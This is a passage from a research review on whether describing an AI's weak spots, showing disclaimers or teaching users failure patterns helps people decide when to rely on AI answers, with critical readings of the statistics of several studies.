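| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Answer and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

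People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when the accuracy figure for similar people was low, and more likely to accept one when it was high. Over all eight errors, these effects roughly canceled out, and acceptance of wrong answers didn't change significantly. The main benefit was that people accepted the AI's answer more often in the 32 cases where it was right. This is firmer evidence than Cabrera and colleagues had that telling people about an AI's weak spots can make them rely on it more where it is right, although here the figure appeared on every case.

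The effect on accuracy is less certain. Behzad and colleagues report that people who saw the figures for similar individuals did significantly better than people without AI, but they collected the group without AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random. They did randomize between showing the figures and showing only the AI's answer. Those two groups differed by 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.7, so the difference could be due to chance.

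The figures for similar people also did no better than an ordinary confidence score. Behzad and colleagues suggest that the figures led to slightly better calibrated trust, but the two groups' responses to the AI's errors didn't differ significantly. A clear advantage was unlikely because the researchers selected cases on which both numbers were above 80% or both were below it. On those cases, the figures for similar people couldn't reveal a weak spot that the confidence score missed.

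The display also departed from the principles of Cabrera and colleagues. It showed a number on every case, even when the number was close to the average and gave the user no reason to act differently. The phrase "similar individuals" didn't specify what those individuals had in common, so the user couldn't build a mental model that would still help her without the display.

### Deciding what to delegate

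In both experiments, people saw the AI's answer before making their final decision. Spitzer and Holstein (2026), in *Believing vs. Achieving*, asked 240 people to either answer each case in an income task themselves or delegate it to the AI. One group had information about how well the AI performed across different features of the cases, another about how those features were distributed in the data, a third had both, and a fourth had neither.

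Participants tended to rate the AI as more capable on individual cases than they had rated it in general beforehand, which Spitzer and Holstein call "AI optimism". Information about the AI's performance removed this optimism and strengthened the link between participants' case-by-case ratings of the AI and their decisions to delegate. These changes did not improve performance, because the ratings were a poor guide to which cases the AI should handle. The study was exploratory, but it suggests that people can correct a general bias about an AI and still misjudge its ability on particular cases.

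A user deciding whether to rely on the AI needs to know her own accuracy as well as the AI's. In a preregistered study, *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) found that displaying the AI's uncertainty did not by itself improve decisions. When people also received guidance about what humans and the AI are each good at, they more often relied on themselves when that was the right choice, and team performance improved "to some extent".

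Descriptions could also come from a team's own record. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AIs answering questions together, recommends showing the AI's successes and failures in each domain as the work goes on, not only a fixed summary made beforehand. Such a record would adjust to a new model without new testing, but it would be unreliable at first. Over ten questions in one domain, an AI that is 80% accurate has about a one-in-eight chance of scoring 60% or lower. A designer would have to wait for more data or state how few cases the score is based on.

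## General warnings and statements of limitations

Most people who use a chatbot see a disclaimer but never a description of where it fails. ChatGPT, for example, has displayed "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." below its conversations. Some people also read a notice before they first use a system, and a few look up the developer's published documentation.

A disclaimer is the same on every answer, so it gives users no reason to doubt one answer more than another. A notice can describe a weakness of the AI, but users have to remember it and recognize the cases it applies to. Documentation can list error rates for many kinds of cases, but users are unlikely to have it open while they decide.

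In the 100-case example, always following the AI gives 80 right answers. Suppose a disclaimer makes the user warier of every answer, so that she ignores the AI on half of the cases, picked at random. She gains 3 right answers in the failure region and loses 8 elsewhere, for a total of 75. General wariness lowers her score here because the AI is better than she is overall. (It would help someone who was more accurate than the AI.)

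A disclaimer can still help a user if it prompts her to check the AI's answers. Suppose the AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If she corrects 30% of the 20 errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the 80 right answers, she gains 6 and loses 4, for a total of 82 right answers. The benefit depends on how well she can check, which the disclaimer doesn't change.

### What people already know

Most US adults already know that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 of them in May 2025. Of these, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does.

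The respondents also marked which phrases in sample notices they found helpful. They liked "Verify the results" about four times as often as they disliked it, but for "AI can make mistakes" the ratio was only 1.5. The researchers, from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, recommend that companies give clear advice on checking instead of repeating vague warnings. Some respondents wanted more than that, including one who asked, "What categories are more reliable?"

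Advice to check an AI's answers still leaves users to decide which ones to check. Of the people who described their habits, 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, so they will miss errors that look plausible.

Warnings in the answers themselves have become rare, at least in medicine. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found medical disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. In 11% of the answers, the model stated that it wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The rate was below 2% for 21 of the models but 91% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Advice to consult a professional appeared in 85% of all the answers.

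### Disclaimers and decisions

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's disclaimer on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses in three written cases. The students then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had rejected, and could change their answer. Half saw the disclaimer prominently displayed with the feedback. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the disclaimer and 15.3% without it.

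The title of Kıyak and colleagues' paper overstates the result. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the disclaimer could have roughly halved the share of changed diagnoses or doubled it. As they note, the students ignored the AI's advice about 85% of the time even without a warning, which left little reliance for a warning to reduce. Because they wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, the study can't show whether anyone relied on the AI when it was wrong.

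For *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 participants questions with known answers. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers arranged for the LSAT advice to be right about half the time.

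One group saw only the advice. A second also saw a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their problem. A third saw the advice with GPT-4o's lowest-confidence words highlighted, and a fourth saw GPT-4o's reasoning without the final answer. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the LSAT questions when their own first answer was different. The last column is the first rate divided by the second, so a value of 1 means that people followed right and wrong advice equally often.

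| LSAT questions | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Of the three additions, only the disclaimer significantly raised the ratio (p = 0.04). People who saw it followed wrong advice less often without following right advice less often. The other two additions seem to have made people warier of all advice, although the drop in following right advice wasn't significant for either.

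This is the best result for a general warning in any of these experiments, but it is fragile. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons between this ratio and the control group's, counting the three ways they scored the jar estimates, so one p-value of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio on the jars, where people gave the advice less weight. Final accuracy on the LSAT questions didn't differ significantly between groups either. Each participant saw the disclaimer on only four answers, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes, as hospital staff do with constant alarms.

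*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) provides similarly tentative support from a classroom experiment. In it, 199 computer science students used a GPT-4 tutor for a database assignment. For half of them, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check the information. The first question was so hard that the tutor often explained it badly. After using the tutor, students lost an average of 0.10 points on a one-point question, yet became more confident in their answers. With the disclaimer, 42% of students left their original answer unchanged, compared with 36% without it. The researchers conclude that disclaimers may reduce overreliance, but with about 100 students per group, this six-point gap could easily be due to chance.

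### Less trust, but the same conclusions

Longer warnings do reduce trust. The evidence that they also change what people conclude or do is much weaker.

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), participants read a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT had written most of the article after being told to be biased. The first experiment had 603 US participants in six groups. One group saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after the article. Before the article, another group read a 174-word passage explaining why AI can be biased or make things up. Everyone then rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory and their trust in AI-generated information.

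The disclaimer had no significant effect on either rating. The longer passage lowered trust in AI, but participants who read it agreed with the article's claims about as much as those who read no warning. Spearing and colleagues suggest that these participants may have become more skeptical of AI in general without knowing enough economics to find the flaws in this article.

The second experiment had 620 participants and used an article that included invented experts and statistics. One group then read a 77-word correction, which summarized criticisms of the theory and stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. The correction significantly reduced agreement with the article's claims. A longer version of the general passage again lowered trust without significantly reducing agreement. When people read both the correction and the general passage, their agreement was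 no longer significantly higher than that of people who hadn't read the misleading article.

The pattern favors specific corrections over general warnings, but a direct comparison found no significant difference between them (p = 0.41). The correction also came after the article and addressed only that text, so a designer could write a similar one only after someone had found the error. Finally, the study measured agreement with claims about economic policy, which is quite different from deciding whether to use an AI's answer.

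A more detailed warning doesn't necessarily help users decide when to rely on an AI. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 384 US adults a series of cards about the risks of language models, each with an example conversation about health. The cards described either general risks or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how language models produce them. Another 116 people saw only the line "AI can make mistakes".

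The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. But people who had seen the cards were no more confident in deciding when to use AI for health information (3.85, compared with 3.97 for the disclaimer alone). Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's decisions improved.

In an exploratory analysis, the cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a health condition. They had no significant effect on this preference for emotional companionship or lifestyle advice. A fairly general warning may therefore make people more cautious on some tasks than on others, although the study can't show whether these were the right tasks.

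### The overall pattern

The review by Blanchard and colleagues covers 18 studies, including some on medical students, misinformation and the LSAT. It concludes that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organization to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Citing sources seems to work better, probably because it makes an answer easier to check. The reviewers also call information about where an AI tends to fail "more promising".

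The first conclusion fits the evidence, if "weak" means that nobody has shown a reliable benefit. Most of the studies were too small, or too far from real decisions, to rule out a benefit. The contrast with targeted information is less well supported and depends partly on the study by Cabrera and colleagues, whose results the review overstates. The review also cites the LSAT study as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior, but doesn't mention that the disclaimer was the only intervention that improved people's use of the advice.

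None of the 18 studies randomly assigned people to see a general disclaimer, a description of the AI's weak spots or neither, and then compared their decisions on the same cases. Such a comparison would settle more than either set of studies can. The reviewers add that none varied the subject matter to see whether people check more carefully on topics where they know the AI is error-prone.

### Notices before first use

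Many notices describe what a system is for rather than where it fails. In the classroom experiment, some students read the tutor's full instructions before using it, some read a summary of its goals and restrictions, and others read an unrelated text. Neither notice affected their performance. Students who had read one expected the tutor to be more helpful, and their opinion of it fell further after they used it. Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a spoken agent three times. For some of them, the agent described its own capabilities, but their mental models of what it could do were no better than other people's, and both groups learned what it could do by using it.

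Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied a notice about an actual weakness of an AI that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of skin lesions. A representative UK sample of 418 people rated the AI's predictions. With each photograph, they saw a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score that reflected how familiar this kind of image was to the AI, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

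Before they started, the participants read one of five introductions. The last column of the table shows their average trust in individual predictions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Introduction | Examples | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Low information | None | 67 |
| Positive examples | Two very confident predictions | 70 |
| Negative examples | Two very unconfident predictions | 71 |
| Full disclosure | One of each | 71 |
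| Limitation | One of each, plus a demonstration of a weakness | 73 |

The weakness was that rotating, blurring or changing the brightness of a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same. The "negative examples" were cases where the AI was unsure, not wrong, so the experiment didn't test teaching with examples of errors.

Positive and negative examples did not differ in effect. Trust in individual predictions differed significantly only between the limitation group and the low-information group. Unexpectedly, the limitation group, which had learned about a weakness, trusted the predictions about six points more and estimated the AI's accuracy about six points higher. On a general questionnaire about trust in the AI, differences between the groups disappeared once the researchers took people's prior attitudes into account.

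The limitation group's trust was six points higher than the low-information group's, but it also saw two examples and an explanation of them, so the gap doesn't show that admitting a weakness raises trust. The fairest comparison is with the full-disclosure group, which saw everything except the demonstration. That difference was about two points and not significant. People may trust an AI a little more when they know more about it.

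Each participant then rated 15 cases from one of five sets, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's actual performance on the cases that person saw. For trust in individual predictions, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in this distance, and the introductions added only about 3%. The researchers conclude that experience with the AI matters more than what people learn beforehand.

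Part of this difference comes from how they measured calibration. Suppose everyone rated every prediction 70. Their ratings would be close to the truth in a set where the AI was right 70% of the time and far from it in a set where it was right half the time. The set would then explain all of the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed anything about the AI. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introductions added 5.4%.

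The participants also never found out whether a prediction was right. That may be why their ratings didn't become more accurate over the 15 cases, and it makes the experiment a poor test of what people learn from experience with feedback. Most importantly, the study measured trust judgments but never required anyone to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the results can't show whether any of the introductions would reduce overreliance.

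People do change their behavior when they can see an AI's errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 577 participants, in which errors were inserted into 10%, 30% or 50% of an AI's diagrams. The more errors people saw, the less they used the AI. Errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. This suggests that people responded mainly to how often the AI failed, which is all they could learn from a general warning.

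### Model cards and the law

A model card is a short document that accompanies an AI model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. They wanted cards to list the uses a model is and isn't suitable for, its performance on different groups of people and in different conditions, and any other caveats. A complete card could therefore include failure regions, but cards are generally voluntary and many are incomplete. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that only 17.4% of the cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had anything in the section on bias, risks and limitations.

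The EU AI Act makes some of this information compulsory. It classifies certain AI systems as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Under Article 13, these systems must come with instructions for use that cover, among other things:

- the system's intended purpose
- its expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it
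- circumstances that could lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, its performance on specific groups of people.

The second and fourth items come close to requiring behavior descriptions. However, the instructions are for the "deployer", the organization or professional that uses the system, such as a hospital. A hospital could receive a full account of where a classifier fails without its doctors ever seeing that account beside a patient's result. Article 14 goes a little further and requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limitations and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

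As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases until December 2027.

Most everyday uses of chatbots fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to explain the models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build products with them, but it doesn't require those companies to pass the explanation on to the public. The transparency rules in Article 50 concern whether people know they are dealing with an AI or AI-generated content, not how often the AI errs.

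It is largely unknown whether any of these documents improves users' decisions. None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed tested a model card or instructions for use. Mozannar and colleagues came closest with their human-AI card, but their experiments didn't isolate its effect. Official-looking documents might even make people less careful. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which certifying an AI system raised people's trust before they had used it and made them less vigilant.

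## Testing whether people can learn a language model's failure patterns

In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, lessons about GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses did not raise people's scores on exam questions. GPT-3.5's errors might have had no pattern worth teaching, or the algorithm used to find patterns might have missed one. People might also have learned the pattern without scoring any higher. Stringham and colleagues tested these explanations one at a time. Like GPT-3.5, the other models they examined are now out of date.

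### Did teachable patterns exist?

The researchers looked for patterns in questions that had already been sorted into groups. MMLU labels each question with a subject. MathCAMPS, a collection of 4,900 school math problems, labels each problem with one of 49 skills from the standards for kindergarten to eighth grade. The researchers counted a group as worth teaching if its ratio of wrong to right answers was at least 0.5, which means at least one answer in three was wrong.

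| Model and questions | Groups worth teaching | Share of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-3.5, health subjects in MMLU | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5, math subjects in MMLU | 5 | 100% |

So there were patterns to teach, but in the last row every math subject passed the threshold. Together, the five patterns show only that GPT-3.5 was bad at math, which doesn't help anyone choose between two math questions. GPT-4o's single pattern is easy to remember but leaves out 89% of its errors. Stringham and colleagues point out that two teams could run the same teaching study on MathCAMPS, one with each model, and reach different conclusions about whether teaching works.

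They also left out one skill on which accuracy was 0%, because such an extreme value would have skewed the analysis. If the answer key was correct, that was the failure region users most needed to know about.

A pattern can pass the threshold without helping people raise their scores. At an error ratio of 0.5, the AI is right about 67% of the time, so taking over from it raises scores only for people who are more accurate than that. People in the exam study were 53% accurate on their own, so they would benefit only where the AI was wrong more than 47% of the time, an error ratio of about 0.9. GPT-3.5 was right less than half the time in only three of that study's 14 subjects.

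### Could automatic methods find the patterns?

Stringham and colleagues then checked whether four methods could rediscover the known patterns from the questions. A language model, o3-mini, rated how well each generated description matched each pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Each pattern's score was its highest rating. When a person rated the descriptions from one method, the scores differed from o3-mini's by 0.05 on average.

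The table summarizes the results for up to seven combinations of model and question set.

| Method | How it works | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | GPT-4o reads all the errors and describes what they share | 3.6 | 2.9–4.5 |
| Mapper graphs | Links overlapping clusters of errors, then describes them | 3.2 | 1.7–4.5 |
| D5 | A language model contrasts the errors with the right answers | 3.0 | 2.4–3.4 |
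| IntegrAI | Finds regions in the embedding space, then describes them | 2.9 | 2.4–3.1 |

A score of 4 usually meant the description was detailed enough to teach, while a 3 often meant it left out something important. For abstract algebra, the description from direct prompting scored 4 and mentioned field extensions, eigenvectors and cyclic groups. IntegrAI's description scored 3 and was about "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which would fit almost any hard math question.

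The researchers also tried giving each method the model's written reasoning. This helped in some cases and hurt in others, partly because the descriptions then tended to focus on how many steps a problem took instead of its subject. IntegrAI's best score, with or without the reasoning, was 3.25. Having fewer patterns to find didn't make the task easier. Direct prompting scored only 3.0 on GPT-4o's single pattern.

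Stringham and colleagues suggest that IntegrAI's imprecise descriptions may have contributed to the null result. That is possible, but the original study also gave IntegrAI each question's subject name, which their test did not. Most of the descriptions IntegrAI produced in the original study simply named a field, such as marketing or sociology.

The scores don't show that direct prompting is ready for use, because they measure only whether a method finds the known patterns. Adding false patterns doesn't lower a method's score. Direct prompting also uses only the errors, so its descriptions may fit many questions the AI gets right, as with the misleading cluster of zebra photographs described earlier.

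### What people learned

For the last step, the researchers measured how well people could anticipate the model's failures instead of measuring team accuracy. They first tried six crowd workers, but trusted only two of them to have understood the task. They then recruited 20 people through their own network, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends.

Each participant read 20 exam questions and recorded whether they would use GPT-3.5, would not use it or were unsure, and why. They didn't have to answer the questions themselves. They then took the lessons, which used the same descriptions as Mozannar and colleagues, and went through the same 20 questions again in a new order.

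Of the 20 participants, 18 improved (p = 0.0009). The average gain was 0.88 standard deviations of the individual gains (Cohen's d). People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, and the others gained 11. Scores rose in nine subjects, fell in four and stayed the same in one. The table shows the largest changes in each direction.

| Subject | Before the lessons | After |
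|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Few participants had expected GPT-3.5 to do badly on global facts, such as countries' military spending. Teaching seems especially worthwhile for weaknesses like this that people wouldn't guess.

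### Why some lessons backfired

The lessons mentioned nearly all of the subjects in which participants improved and none of those in which they got worse. Participants seem to have applied the closest description they could remember. For example, one lesson taught that GPT-3.5 does well on questions related to sociology, which, like moral scenarios, is about how people treat each other. Participants predicted failure on 16 of the moral-scenario questions before the lessons and on only 3 afterwards. In statistics, they expected success on 16 questions before the lessons and 10 afterwards, probably because another lesson had warned them about math and calculations.

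*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) may help explain these mistakes. In a preregistered experiment, 1,250 people saw social media posts in the order an algorithm had ranked them, then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. The experiment used 25 algorithms, some built on language models. People predicted best when the algorithm followed a single concept, they already knew that concept, and they applied it the same way the algorithm did. If any of these conditions failed, their predictions were close to random, even for simple algorithms.

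"Sociology" meets the first two conditions but fails the third if users count moral scenarios as sociology and the algorithm's region excludes them. A designer could test for this before teaching a description by asking a few people which questions fit it. However, Popowski and colleagues studied rankings, not errors, and their participants worked out the concept from examples instead of reading it.

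### What the score measured

Stringham and colleagues describe their score as accuracy in predicting whether the model will succeed or fail. But they write in a screenshot caption that users are evaluated on whether they select the correct options "based on the onboarding". This suggests that an answer counted as correct if it followed the lesson, even if GPT-3.5 did the opposite on that question.

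The results for moral scenarios suggest the same thing. The two percentages match 16 and 3 out of 25 answers, so a prediction of failure apparently counted as correct every time, even though GPT-3.5 got 44% of moral-scenario questions right in the earlier study. In machine learning, participants became more wary of GPT-3.5 and their score fell sharply, although GPT-3.5 had been right on only 43% of those questions. If the lessons did determine the right answers, the score measures how well people applied what they had been taught, and someone could score 100% in a region where the AI is right half the time.

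Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions and tested whether people would apply a lesson where none fitted. The score on these questions rose from 0% before the lessons to 63% after. A score of exactly zero suggests that nobody could earn credit for them beforehand, since people can't recognize that no lesson applies until they have had some lessons. If the overall score includes these questions, they alone raised it by about 16 points (63% of a quarter), about as much as the whole average gain.

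### The missing comparison group

The study had no group that answered twice without lessons in between. Part of the improvement may therefore come from seeing the questions a second time, or from friends of the researchers trying harder once they knew what the study was about.

People can improve at this kind of judgment without any lessons. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45 participants, who saw machine translations of spoken French passages and chose which sentences to send to a professional translator. A separate AI then answered a question about each passage, so the participants' knowledge of the subject didn't matter. Participants earned up to 12 points for a right answer, with points deducted for every sentence sent, and lost 6 points if they missed the error that caused a wrong answer.

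People who knew some French earned more as they worked through the 16 passages. Those with only basic French didn't, and eventually sent more sentences than necessary. Participants most readily noticed translations that were incomplete or unnatural. They had the most trouble detecting errors related to the topic, such as the system's weakness on sports. A written lesson might help most with these, because it can name the topic.

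The strongest evidence that the lessons in the exam-question study changed people's minds is that participants stopped expecting GPT-3.5 to fail on moral scenarios. This change was harmful, and seeing a question twice would hardly explain it. But the figures for each subject rest on about 20 answers, so their exact sizes are unreliable. A better test would randomly assign people to lessons or no lessons, use new questions afterwards and score the predictions against the AI's actual answers.

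### How large a gain could the first study have detected?

The lessons may also have improved team accuracy in the original study by too little for it to show. People scored 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them, and each figure had a standard error of 1.7 points. The standard error of the difference is

√(1.7² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.4 points.

For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, that difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Here that is

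2.8 × 2.4 ≈ 6.7 points.

The study could therefore reliably detect only differences of roughly 7 points or more. Its result is compatible with a loss of up to about 5 points or a gain of up to about 4. It had about a one-in-ten chance of detecting the 1.5-point gain estimated earlier for overruling GPT-3.5 in its weakest subjects. If it had 50 people per group, as the traffic-light study did, it would have needed about 1,000 per group to detect that gain reliably.

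Asking each person more questions would be cheaper than recruiting more people. Participants' scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points, and chance alone would produce about 11 with only 15 questions per person. With 60 questions per person, a study with groups of 50 could detect a difference of about 4 points between groups.

People also used the AI's answer about equally often with and without the lessons. This doesn't show that they ignored the lessons, because they could have used the AI less in its weak subjects and more in its strong ones, leaving the average the same.

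### Team accuracy and failure anticipation

Team accuracy is the ultimate goal, but it depends on more than the lesson. A user may know that the AI will probably fail and still accept its answer because she has no better one. If team accuracy doesn't change, nobody can tell whether she missed the lesson, ignored it or had no way to use it.

Asking a user to predict when the AI will err can test whether she has learned its failure patterns, even if she isn't good at the task herself, but it can't show that her decisions improve, because predicting an error is easier than correcting it. The wording of the question also matters. Stringham and colleagues asked people whether they would use the AI, and someone who knows nothing about a subject might sensibly say yes even if she expects the AI to be wrong more often than not.

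Overall accuracy can be a poor measure of what a user knows about a model that rarely fails. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right. A user who predicts success every time is 90% accurate but has learned nothing about the AI's failures. Another user flags 15 cases, including 8 of the 10 errors. She catches most of the errors but is only 91% accurate, because she also flags 7 successes and misses 2 errors. Researchers should therefore report separately how many failures people anticipate and how many successes they wrongly flag.

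Asking people how well they understand the AI is no substitute for testing their predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions before and after seeing its explanations. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### No agreed measure of reliance

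Researchers can also judge teaching by whether people rely on the AI at the right times, but they don't agree on how to measure that. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, which can't show whether people relied on the AI appropriately. Thirteen measured overreliance, and only 8 measured underreliance.

The two main ways of counting can give very different figures for the same behavior. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions, then sees the AI's answers and can change her own. Her first answer and the AI's are both right on 45 questions and both wrong on 15. Only the AI is right on 30, and she switches to its answer on 24 of them. Only she is right on the other 10, and she switches to the AI's wrong answer on 6 of them.

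| | All cases | Only cases where the two disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice she accepted (overreliance) | 21 of 25 (84%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Right advice she rejected (underreliance) | 6 of 75 (8%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |

Two of the experiments used a third scheme, which is based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. This reverses some of the labels. For example, switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is "appropriate reliance" in the first scheme but "beneficial over-reliance" in the third.

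The second column of the table can be filled in only for experiments where people answered before they saw the AI's advice, as they did in 20 of the 22. Participants in the original exam study saw GPT-3.5's answer along with the question, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a person who agreed with the AI had been persuaded by it.

Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the experiments recruited laypeople and 7 used a simulated AI. Most of the measures are designed for an AI that gives one answer, which is right or wrong and which the user accepts or rejects. Few studies had examined reliance on generative AI, whose outputs people can edit, question or use in part.

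Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for such work in *Offloading Score*. They record the steps a person takes with an AI tool and use a language model to estimate how many steps the same work would take without it. The score is the share of steps saved, so someone who needs 6 steps instead of 10 scores 0.4. They tested the measure on 40 developers who had either one or four hours to build web applications, since earlier research suggests that people rely on tools more under time pressure.

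The score was 0.45 with the short deadline and 0.31 with the long one (p = 0.018). The share of AI-written code that developers kept did not differ significantly, nor did how demanding they found the work. But that share was 15% with the short deadline and 5% with the long one (p = 0.072), so a larger study might well have detected a difference there too.

The score also doesn't show whether the reliance was wise. Developers who offloaded more to the AI usually understood their finished code less well, but some offloaded a lot and still understood it well, apparently because they had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task.

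## Describing the weaknesses of general-purpose language models

The weaknesses of language models are harder to find and describe than those of a program built for one task, because people give language models emails, contracts, homework and code. A program that looks for collapsed lungs receives only chest X-rays, so a hospital can test it on a sample of its own X-rays and expect similar results in daily use.

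No test set can represent every use of a general-purpose language model. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) mentions a business owner who wants a model to reply to clients' emails. She has no obvious test to consult, and nobody could write one for every task people think of.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, also notes that small changes in a request's phrasing, formatting or context length can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A description such as "often fails at unit conversion" may therefore hold for one phrasing but not another. Users can reword a request, split it into steps or add context until it resembles the requests the model handles well. Gans counts this skill as part of mastering the tool, and a good description could tell users which of these changes helps.

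Answers can also be partly right. Suppose a model writes summaries that each contain 20 factual statements, and each statement independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. The error rate is 2% if a researcher counts statements, but 33% if she counts summaries with at least one mistake. Computing coverage and error ratio requires judging every answer right or wrong, so changing the rule for what counts as an error can create or remove a failure region.

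### What people conclude from one answer

A benchmark score assumes a fixed mix of questions. If question *x* makes up a share *p*(*x*) of the test, and *t*(*x*) is 1 when the model answers it correctly and 0 otherwise, the score is Σ *p*(*x*)*t*(*x*). In everyday use, people choose the questions according to what they believe the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace *p*(*x*) with *h*(*x* | *f*), the mix of questions that people give to a particular model *f*:

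Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) *t*(*x*).

A model that is at least as good as another on every question can still score lower in use, because users choose which questions to give it. In the researchers' example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user might correctly limit the weaker model to arithmetic but conclude that the stronger one can do any math. If she gives the stronger model equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets two-thirds of them right, while the weaker model gets all its arithmetic questions right. The stronger model still gives twice as many right answers, so whether she is worse off depends on how much harm the wrong ones do.

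To learn how people form these beliefs, Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks were chosen to be difficult for language models.

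For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. This is evidence against the common worry that one impressive answer makes people trust a model on unrelated tasks. People did generalize between questions that seemed related, which can mislead them because a model's abilities can differ from a person's. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly calculated an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. It also worked out where a soccer player ended up after several swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. In both cases, participants who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

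The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict from the text of two questions whether people would revise their estimate. Given one pair that led to a revision and one that didn't, it could tell them apart about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the earlier answer was right. People therefore generalize in fairly consistent ways, and a designer might use such predictions to find where users are likely to be misled. BERT also predicted more revisions after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

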